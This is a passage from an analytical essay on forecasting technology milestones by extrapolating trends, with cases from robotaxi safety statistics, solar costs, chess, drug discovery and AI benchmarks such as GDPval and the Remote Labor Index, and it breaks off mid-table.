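| 2017 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

Waymo had 63 disengagements in 2017. The car made an unwanted manoeuvre in 19 of them, misperceived something in 16 and had a hardware problem in 13. Another road user's recklessness caused only one. In November, its best month, Waymo drove 30,517 miles with one disengagement, more than five times the distance it averaged per disengagement that year, so a short run of good results was weak evidence of reliability.

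Disengagement rates are even harder to compare between companies. In 2025 the robotaxi company Zoox drove 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times as far as Waymo, while Nuro, which supplies Uber, drove 646. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used Nuro's figure to argue that the company was not ready. It may be right, but the companies tested on different roads, and wide, quiet streets are easier to drive than central San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles describes the disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Cruise no longer runs robotaxis, although in 2019 it reported 12,221 miles per disengagement, slightly more than Waymo the year before.

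Even Waymo's own figures may not be comparable over time. They less than doubled between 2018 and 2025, while Waymo built a real taxi business. Companies do not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit. Once Waymo's cars could handle an area without a driver, those miles could drop out of the statistics, and the test drivers could move on to whatever the cars still handled poorly. The metric may have stalled partly because the technology was improving, much as the triple product fell in NIF's best fusion shots.

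California has dropped the metric. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, companies instead report system failures, stranded cars, hard braking and miles driven. The California DMV says people it consulted wanted to avoid overreporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

### Counting the doublings

Suppose a car has one serious failure every M miles and needs to reach one every R miles. If M doubles every d years, the wait is

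d × log₂(R/M) years.

Going from one serious failure per 10,000 miles to one per 100 million is a 10,000-fold improvement, or 13.3 doublings. Even if the distance between failures kept doubling every year from 2018, that improvement would take about 13 years, until 2031.

How reliable self-driving cars need to be depends heavily on what counts as a serious failure. The table uses rates for human drivers from two crash studies discussed below and the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

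| What must be as rare as with human drivers | Miles per event, human drivers | Doublings from 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crash that police record | 246,000 | 4.6 |
| Crash with an injury | 670,000 | 6.1 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 4.8 million | 8.9 |
| Death | 92 million | 13.2 |

A twofold error in the target shifts the forecast by only one doubling, but choosing the wrong row can shift it by eight. The doubling time matters even more. Waymo's miles per disengagement doubled in roughly two years between 2016 and 2018, and at that pace 13 doublings would take about 26 years.

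A disengagement isn't a crash. If every disengagement would have led to a crash without the test driver, Waymo in 2018 was more than four doublings short of human drivers on police-recorded crashes. If only one in a hundred would have, its 11,000 miles per disengagement correspond to 1.1 million miles per crash, and Waymo was four times better than human drivers. The published mileage and disengagement totals don't show which fraction is closer to the truth. To set a required value for this metric, a forecaster needs to know what fraction of disengagements would have led to crashes, and that fraction can change as engineers fix faults or companies give test drivers new instructions.

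Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, called the work a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99% of the time has two. Each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold and, he said, takes about the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, the 10,000-fold improvement above, which is four nines, would take seven to ten years.

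Equal work for each nine means steady doubling, so Karpathy is not describing a slowdown. But passengers notice the later nines less. The early nines turn a car that constantly needs a driver to take over into one that gives an impressive ride. Later ones might reduce crashes from one per million miles to one per ten million, and hardly anyone travels far enough in a lifetime to tell the difference.

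### How many miles it takes to prove it

Being safe enough is a separate problem from proving it. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If a fleet drives n miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a fleet kills no more people than human drivers do, it therefore has to cover

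3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. At the human death rate, cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for that many deaths to occur, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time.

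A mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects to the fleet size behind the 400-year estimate. A hundred thousand cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a good objection, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether to allow that many cars on the road in the first place.

The same formula shows why demonstrations misled people. A 30-mile ride without a failure is good evidence only that the car fails less often than once every 10 miles. Karpathy had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close.

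### The service in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary business in parts of the United States. Waymo's service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October. The company reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

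The best usage figures come from California's utilities regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from them that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But growth had slowed. Weekly rides in September were only 8% above the previous peak, in April, and rides over the whole quarter fell by 3%.

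Tesla is far behind Waymo in driverless miles. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news item that cites the trade site Electrek, put Tesla's total at 380,000 driverless miles in July 2026. Waymo's cars cover nearly that distance in California every day.

This is still tiny compared with ordinary driving. The United States has about 280 million registered vehicles, or about 70,000 for every Waymo vehicle. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, which is how far Americans together drive in about 45 minutes.

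### Crash rates against human drivers

Comparing crash rates is difficult because self-driving companies had to report almost any contact, while people report only about half of their crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, therefore looked for the self-driving incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reviewed reports of 736 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept 159, including the doubtful ones. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

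Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles. People driving in the same urban areas in the same years had 4.06. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

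Waymo publishes its own comparison, which runs to June 2026. It takes the opposite approach to unreported crashes, raising the human injury rate to allow for them. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. The table shows crashes with any injury per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's cars, by Waymo | People, by Waymo | Waymo's cars, by IIHS | People, by IIHS |
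|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All areas studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

The two overall reductions are almost identical, at 82% and 81%, but the figures for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of five. The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from weighting the figure towards the busiest streets. Waymo's 90% reduction for San Francisco depends heavily on that adjustment, while the IIHS figures give a 76% reduction.

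Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. In 25.3 million miles of driving, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were nearly as large when compared with people driving the latest cars.

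One old worry was that self-driving cars brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended one another, though the difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did.

The injury figures overstate Waymo's safety advantage because about half of its cars in the IIHS crashes were empty and had no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared how often the more serious crashes injured someone and found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles. Empty miles also don't transport any passengers. If half of Waymo's miles had a passenger aboard, its police-reportable crash rate would be about 2.6 per million miles with a passenger,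 still 37% below the human rate.

The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still be less safe than a careful driver. The result also covers only one company. IIHS found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a rate, because Cruise's mileage was not available. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operation that October.

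Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. Waymo's 271 million miles are just short of RAND's smallest figure, which applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Average human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, which is too few to tell whether a difference in Waymo's count reflects safety or luck.

### Area, weather and remote help

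Waymo's cars drive only inside areas the company has chosen. The company's crash comparison leaves out freeways, and its data come from five areas with little or no snow. Waymo now serves Denver, where snow is common, so evidence on winter driving should follow. In 2026 it stopped using freeways for more than two months before resuming at the end of July. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because of floods.

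The cars can also request help from a remote worker when they cannot determine, for example, which lane a row of traffic cones has closed. The worker may answer a question or suggest a path, but Waymo says the car stays in control throughout. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles, compared with one disengagement every 19,234 miles in Waymo's 2025 tests.

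The two figures measure different things. A test driver takes over because something might be about to go wrong, while a remote worker mostly helps a car that has already stopped safely. Such stops cost money and hold up traffic, but they needn't be dangerous. Still, if the milestone is a car that never needs human help, the 206 is the relevant figure.

### Late, or still to come?

One reading is that the trend was sound but the promised date was too early. Ford and Cruise promised roughly what several cities now have, a taxi service that works in parts of the city, though it came about five years late and from a different company. Crash rates and the growth in driverless miles also support this reading. Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to the company's own figures in Teoh and colleagues' study. That is a doubling about every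 six months, though from almost nothing. Thirteen doublings from 2018 would have pointed to 2031 for the strictest standard in the table above, so a long wait was predictable from the start.

The other reading is that the promised self-driving car has still not arrived. Musk's million robotaxis needed a car that could work almost anywhere, and IIHS notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that cars able to drive themselves in all conditions do not yet exist. Karpathy takes this view. He defines self-driving as people no longer needing a driving licence, and he said in 2025 that the work was "not even near done". He also suspected that companies had moved the human out of sight rather than removing them, though he added that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

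Each reading is right about a different milestone. The evidence now favours the view that a city taxi service arrived late. Low crash rates on chosen streets are weak evidence of a general driver, because a company can keep them low by avoiding streets its cars can't handle. Better evidence would be a company needing less preparation for each new city, or maintaining the same crash rates through a Denver winter. A decline in the need for remote help per mile would also count, but it was the same in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

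## How often extrapolated trends have delivered

Fusion, clock speed, BLEU and driverless cars are well known partly because the forecasts went wrong. People write histories of the failure to build a fusion power station, but hardly anyone writes about polyethylene, which got cheaper by roughly a tenth a year for well over a decade. A list of ten famous failures doesn't show how often trends fail. The failure rate would be 50% if those were the only failures among twenty trends, and 0.5% if there were two thousand trends.

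A forecaster's fifth check is therefore to look at how a fair sample of past trends turned out. A sample is fair if its cases are picked by a rule that ignores their outcomes, and all of them are counted. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener accidentally created one in 1967 by publishing a list of one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half were good forecasts that came true by then. About 80% of those in computing and communication were right, so the other fields must have done considerably worse.

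Those were predictions of inventions. For trends in a number, the best evidence comes from researchers who replayed old forecasts by the thousand.

### Replaying old forecasts

In hindcasting, a researcher picks a past year, makes a forecast using only the data available by then, and compares it with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for the costs of 62 technologies, each with between 10 and 39 years of data. It tested six formulas, including a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles.

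Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, with each doubling taking about the same number of years. A third formula, which combined both laws, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. For the remaining formulas, the square root of the error (in log units) grew by about 0.025 for each extra year ahead. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that when one of the two laws missed badly, the other usually missed by a similar amount in the same direction, so a forecaster gains little by switching between them.

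Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of prices.

### The size of the error

Take the logarithm of the price. Suppose that each year it changes by a fixed average amount plus a random step, and that the random steps have a standard deviation of K. A forecaster estimates the average from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years into the future. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways:

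- Random steps will continue to happen. Each adds K² to the variance, so τ years of them add K²τ.
- The estimated average is itself a little off, because it comes from only m noisy changes. Its variance is K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the average by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m.

The past steps are independent of the future ones, so the two parts add up:

variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

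With K = 0.1 and ten years of past data, the variance for a forecast ten years ahead is 0.01 × (10 + 100/10) = 0.2. The standard deviation is √0.2, or about 0.45, which converts from logarithms to a factor of e^0.45, or about 1.6. The true price should therefore lie between the forecast divided by 1.6 and the forecast multiplied by 1.6 about two times in three. For a forecast twenty years ahead from the same data, the factor is 2.2.

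For real technologies, Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as this formula predicts, mainly because fast years tend to follow fast years. Doubling the variance raises the factor from 1.6 to 1.9. They also found some evidence that progress was slightly slower than the trend at horizons beyond eleven years.

Someone who needs a date cares more about a forecast's error in years than its error as a factor. The table applies the simple formula to five of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, again using ten years of past data to forecast ten years ahead. The last column converts the error to years by dividing it by the average yearly fall, both in log units.

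| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | K | Typical error after ten years | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (United States) | 8% | 0.05 | factor of 1.3 | 3 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | factor of 2.0 | 7 |
| Memory chips | 36% | 0.38 | factor of 5.5 | 4 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | factor of 2.9 | 2 |
| Genome sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | factor of 41 | 4 |

Technologies that improve quickly also tend to improve erratically. Errors in forecast prices therefore vary greatly between technologies, but errors in forecast dates are all years rather than decades.

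This record is encouraging, but the sample is not representative. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which ones to drop. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals or metals. Both studies used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep decades of records for a product that succeeds. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant. The evidence therefore suggests that a technology with a track record of getting cheaper usually continues to do so.

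The databases also contain only costs. They include the transistor, which kept getting cheaper, but they have no room for clock speed, which stalled.

More importantly, the formula can estimate only the chance that a price or score reaches a certain value by 2036, not the chance that the milestone then follows.

### Experts and dated predictions

Experts ought to know things that a price series leaves out, such as which factories are about to open. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether this knowledge makes expert forecasts more accurate than extrapolated trends. They compared the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies with earlier expert forecasts and with forecasts generated from past data using Moore's and Wright's laws.

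The simple models' central forecasts were closer to the true cost than the experts' were, and their ranges included it more often. But both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suggest this happened because governments and markets were transforming the whole energy sector. The six technologies therefore provide less evidence than six independent cases would, since one wave of policy may account for most of the misses. When experts forecast costs for 2030, they generally gave narrower ranges than the models did, which is worrying because earlier expert ranges had included the true cost less often.

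Forecasts that give a date for an event are closer to what a milestone forecaster does. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of such forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Predicted dates were too late as often as they were too early, though famous cases such as fusion and robotaxis can lead readers to expect mostly early ones. Forecasts about computing and robotics were more accurate than those about other fields, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data. Albright's review also found that computing forecasts did better.

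*Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, has a poor record of picking breakthrough technologies, according to *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. The paper suggests that the magazine focused too much on new science, and that forecasters would do better to watch for components, such as lasers and chips, that have been improving rapidly for decades.

### Solar power, chess and genomes

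Solar power is the best-known case in which extrapolating a trend worked better than asking experts. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013. From 1980 the price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year. Someone who extrapolated that trend from 2010 would have expected modules to be 65% cheaper by 2020.

Official forecasters greatly underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing it would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and every one was below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Solar therefore became 80% cheaper over the decade, rather than the 23% implied by the average projection. Many of the modellers had assumed a maximum growth rate for renewables and a "floor cost" below which the price could never drop, but solar repeatedly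 fell below these floors. *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (Naam, 2020) found that solar power cost less than a quarter of what the International Energy Agency had forecast in 2010, and less than half of what Naam had forecast in 2011, even though Naam's forecast was the most optimistic in the comparison.

In *Are we too pessimistic?*, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025) reviewed cost projections for solar, wind and batteries. According to pv magazine, about half of the costs projected for 2050 had already been reached.

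The milestone here was solar electricity cheaper than electricity from fossil fuels. Farmer and Lafond had considered a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and never got cheaper. If the trend held, solar would become cheaper than this rival in about 2024. IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025) reports that new solar power in 2024 was on average 41% cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative. IRENA is an intergovernmental agency for renewable energy, so it has an interest in the result, but the margin is wide. The figure excludes the cost of storing power for the night, so a grid that runs mostly on solar is a further milestone with its own requirements.

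The average cost then stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs 2025*. One flat year is no reason to abandon the trend, because missing the expected 10% fall is well within one standard deviation if electricity costs vary about as much as module prices do.

In chess the link was almost pure arithmetic. Players get their ratings from their results against other rated players. Under the usual Elo system, a player who is d points ahead should score on average

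1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, which comes to 0.64 for a lead of 100. A machine rated above the world champion is therefore, by definition, one that should beat the champion more often than not. Chess programs climbed from ordinary club strength in the late 1960s to grandmaster strength in the late 1980s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The match lasted only six games and Deep Blue won it by a single point, so it was weak proof of superiority, but the programs kept improving afterwards.

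The same ratings were no use for predicting a more ambitious milestone, a machine that could think in a general way. Some early AI researchers had hoped that any machine able to play master chess would have to think this way, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

The first human genome took more than ten years and $3 billion to sequence, while later ones took a few days and about $1,000, according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*. The $3 billion also paid for learning how to do it, so the true fall in cost is smaller than the three-millionfold drop these figures imply. Sequencing had the most erratic costs of all the technologies Farmer and Lafond examined. A forecaster in the early 2000s would have been right to expect cheap genomes, but it would have been unwise to promise a price for a particular year.

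Cheap genomes were supposed to lead to new medicines, and there the trend did much worse.

### Cheaper tools, dearer drugs

The tools of drug research improved about as fast as computer chips. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, quote some of the gains:

- During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year.
- The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.
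- Working out a protein's structure from X-rays takes less than a thousandth of the labour it did fifty years earlier.
- DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s.

Over the same decades, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years, a hundredfold fall between 1950 and 2010. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards) in 2012. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* points out that approvals held fairly steady, at 20 to 30 in a typical year until about 2010, while the industry spent more and more on each drug.

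In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Lubroth summarises the four causes the 2012 paper proposed. New drugs have to beat a growing number of cheap old ones. Regulators have become more cautious since the thalidomide disaster. Companies got used to solving problems with more money and staff. They also overestimated how much testing vast numbers of molecules would help.

Scannell has since focused mainly on the laboratory tests, the cell cultures and animals that researchers use to predict what a drug will do in people. Scannell and Bosley calculate that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test and the result in patients can matter as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested. The same arithmetic applies to picking the best of many translations by an imperfect score. They also suggest why the tests may have got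 worse on average. A good test for a disease leads to good drugs, and once the patents on those drugs run out, companies have little reason to work on the disease. This happened with bacterial infections and high blood pressure, and research moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the tests are widely considered poor predictors.

Scannell and Bosley report that drug candidates fail in clinical trials more often than in the 1970s. If cheap sequencing and screening had helped researchers pick better candidates, more of them should have survived. Harder diseases may explain some of the increase in failures. The tools may also have helped but been overwhelmed by other forces, in which case drugs would have become even more expensive without them. Nobody can rerun the past sixty years to find out, but it is still difficult to see how anyone could have used the falling cost of sequencing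 to predict how many drugs would follow.

The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, and Scannell's essay describes a modest rise in output per dollar, though with fewer eligible patients for each drug. This is partly because companies turned to rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. Sequencing does help with these, because it identifies patients who share the same fault and lets researchers build a test around it. In the later interview with Lubroth, Scannell was less positive, saying output per dollar had "bumped around flat". *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost of a new drug at over $3.5 billion and concludes that a lasting turnaround "remains elusive".

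Expected financial returns have partly recovered, largely because of the new obesity and diabetes drugs known as GLP-1 therapies. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* estimates that large drug companies' expected return on research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then rose to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 therapies, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%.

### What separates the two groups

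In the three successes, the metric and the milestone were nearly the same thing. Solar power had to become cheap and its metric was a price, while chess programs were measured by the games they had to win. Once the metric reached the required value, little else had to happen. By contrast, a fusion plant needs tritium and maintenance as well as a good plasma, and a drug has to work in patients however cheaply a company found it.

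A forecaster therefore has to judge how well a metric predicts a particular milestone. Falling sequencing costs, for example, were an excellent guide to the thousand-dollar genome but a poor one to new medicines.

The successes also had targets that barely moved. Way and colleagues note that coal, oil and gas cost about the same now as they did 140 years ago, after inflation, so solar power had a nearly fixed price to beat. The best human chess players improved slowly compared with computers. In drug discovery, by contrast, each success made the next one harder. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%, and a new drug has to be better than all of them to be worth its price.

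Another possible difference is repetition. Manufacturers make solar panels by the million and can keep improving the process, whereas governments build a large tokamak once in a generation. Nuclear power, which also comes in large, complicated units, got more expensive while solar got cheaper. Repetition is probably part of the explanation, but it explains chess poorly and doesn't explain clock speed at all, since Intel also sold processors by the million.

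All this is weak evidence. There are eight cases, counting drug discovery with the four earlier failures, and people remember all eight because of how they ended. With so few cases, a feature can easily separate the two groups by luck. A yes-or-no feature decided by coin toss would split the eight cases perfectly into these groups once in 128 tries, and someone who looked through twenty such features would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one that did. Several of the verdicts are also debatable. For example, a city robotaxi service did eventually arrive.

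A proper test would list every metric that people cited in, say, 2000 as a sign that some milestone was near, record the link they claimed and the date they gave at the time, and count how many milestones arrived. The hindcasting studies ran an easier test, checking earlier prices against later ones. They show that a forecaster has a good chance of predicting the metric. The nearest thing to a base rate for milestones is still Kahn and Wiener's list, on which fewer than half of the "very likely" innovations came true in time.

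## AI benchmark scores compared with the work AI does

The fusion case showed why forecasters should list what a metric leaves out, and the BLEU case showed why someone should keep comparing the metric with direct judgement of the best systems. Both checks apply to AI with little change. AI developers publish tables of benchmark scores with each new model, and many readers take rising scores as a sign that AI will soon do a large share of paid work. There is now enough evidence to compare the scores with single pieces of work, the output of individual workers, and the output of companies and the economy.

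### How a benchmark works

A benchmark needs a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, which is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school math word problems, and the score is the share of final answers that exactly match the key. A model can therefore reason well but get no credit for a problem because it slips in the last subtraction, or get full credit because it has seen the answer before.

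Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. One way to check it is to examine correlations between tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together across models. They should also correlate more closely with one another than with scores on tests of other abilities. If mathematics scores correlated just as closely with law exam scores, they would probably reflect something more general, such as how well a model follows instructions.

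Bean and 28 other expert reviewers went through 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that many of their makers had done little to establish validity:

- 78% defined the ability they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.
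- 16% used statistical tests or error estimates when comparing results.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Exam questions often cause problems when used in benchmarks. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues note that a model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

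### Contamination and saturation

Contamination means that test questions or answers have got into the data on which developers train a model. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of a benchmark's problems and has also memorised the answers to a random quarter of them. It will score

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70%,

and nobody can tell from the score that ten of those points come from memory. Benchmarks that reuse public material run the greatest risk. The usual defence is to keep the questions private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, gave private test sets more weight in its index in September 2026 to prevent gaming.

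The same update dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, because it was saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too close to the maximum to tell apart. For example, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business* gives scores on the 2025 AIME, a 30-question competition, of 96.88% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 96.68% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The two models differed by an average of 0.06 questions over repeated attempts. A forecaster who follows a saturated test will see scores stop rising even if the models are still improving.

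Test makers respond by writing harder tests, and models have caught up quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 expert-level questions because leading models already scored over 90% on older tests such as MMLU. In early 2025, the best model answered 8% of them correctly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, an average gain of about three percentage points a month since early 2025.

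Some of that gain comes from how people built and ran the test. Its makers had mostly rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer, so scores had to start near zero. Claude Fable 5.2 also had tools, unlike the models in the original paper. Neither difference comes close to explaining a 66-point rise. The score's relevance to paid work is harder to judge, because few jobs consist of answering closed questions with agreed answers.

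### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from 2025 use tasks much closer to paid work, and both compare AI with professionals.

OpenAI built the first of them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, all with at least 60% digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for a customer. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared an AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The AI's score is the share of comparisons in which they judged its work at least as good as the professional's.

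The *Remote Labor Index* comes from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, including product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version of each project as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

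The table gives the best scores at three points in time. The February figures come from Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for the research organisation Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The latest figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
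| At launch, autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Latest published, 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval but on only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. Both figures measure how often an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so someone who knew only one would badly misjudge the other.

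GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, is a real achievement. With that many ties, two equally good workers would each win 43% of the time, so parity would be a score of 57%. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, but random disagreement would pull the score towards parity rather than above it. A rival's model came first at launch, which makes it less likely that OpenAI designed the test to favour its own.

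However, GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Each prompt contains all the information needed for the task, and the model makes one attempt without asking questions. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on talking to other people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. When they gave models less context, the models performed worse.

Like GDPval, the Remote Labor Index leaves out conversation with clients, so that omission can't explain why its scores are so much lower. A more likely reason is the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while most Remote Labor Index projects produce visual or audio work, which Brand and Burnham describe as a general weakness of models. Project length doesn't seem to be the cause, because models did no worse on the longer projects.

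The increase from 2.5% to 15.8%, or from 6 projects to about 38, is far too large to be luck. Some of it came from a better set-up. Models tested at launch had one hour per project, whereas later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise their drafts. But Brand and Burnham report that some of these changes were already in place when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 4%, so most of the improvement probably came from the newer models.

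A low success rate also raises the cost of each acceptable result. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every project had used the full amount, then at a 15.8% success rate each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the freelancers' average price. Most projects probably cost less than the limit, but the client would also have to pay someone to find the one good result in six.

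The center tried to automate this checking and ran into the same problem that the translation contests had with their metrics. It adjusted an AI judge until its scores matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, then applied it to two new models.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
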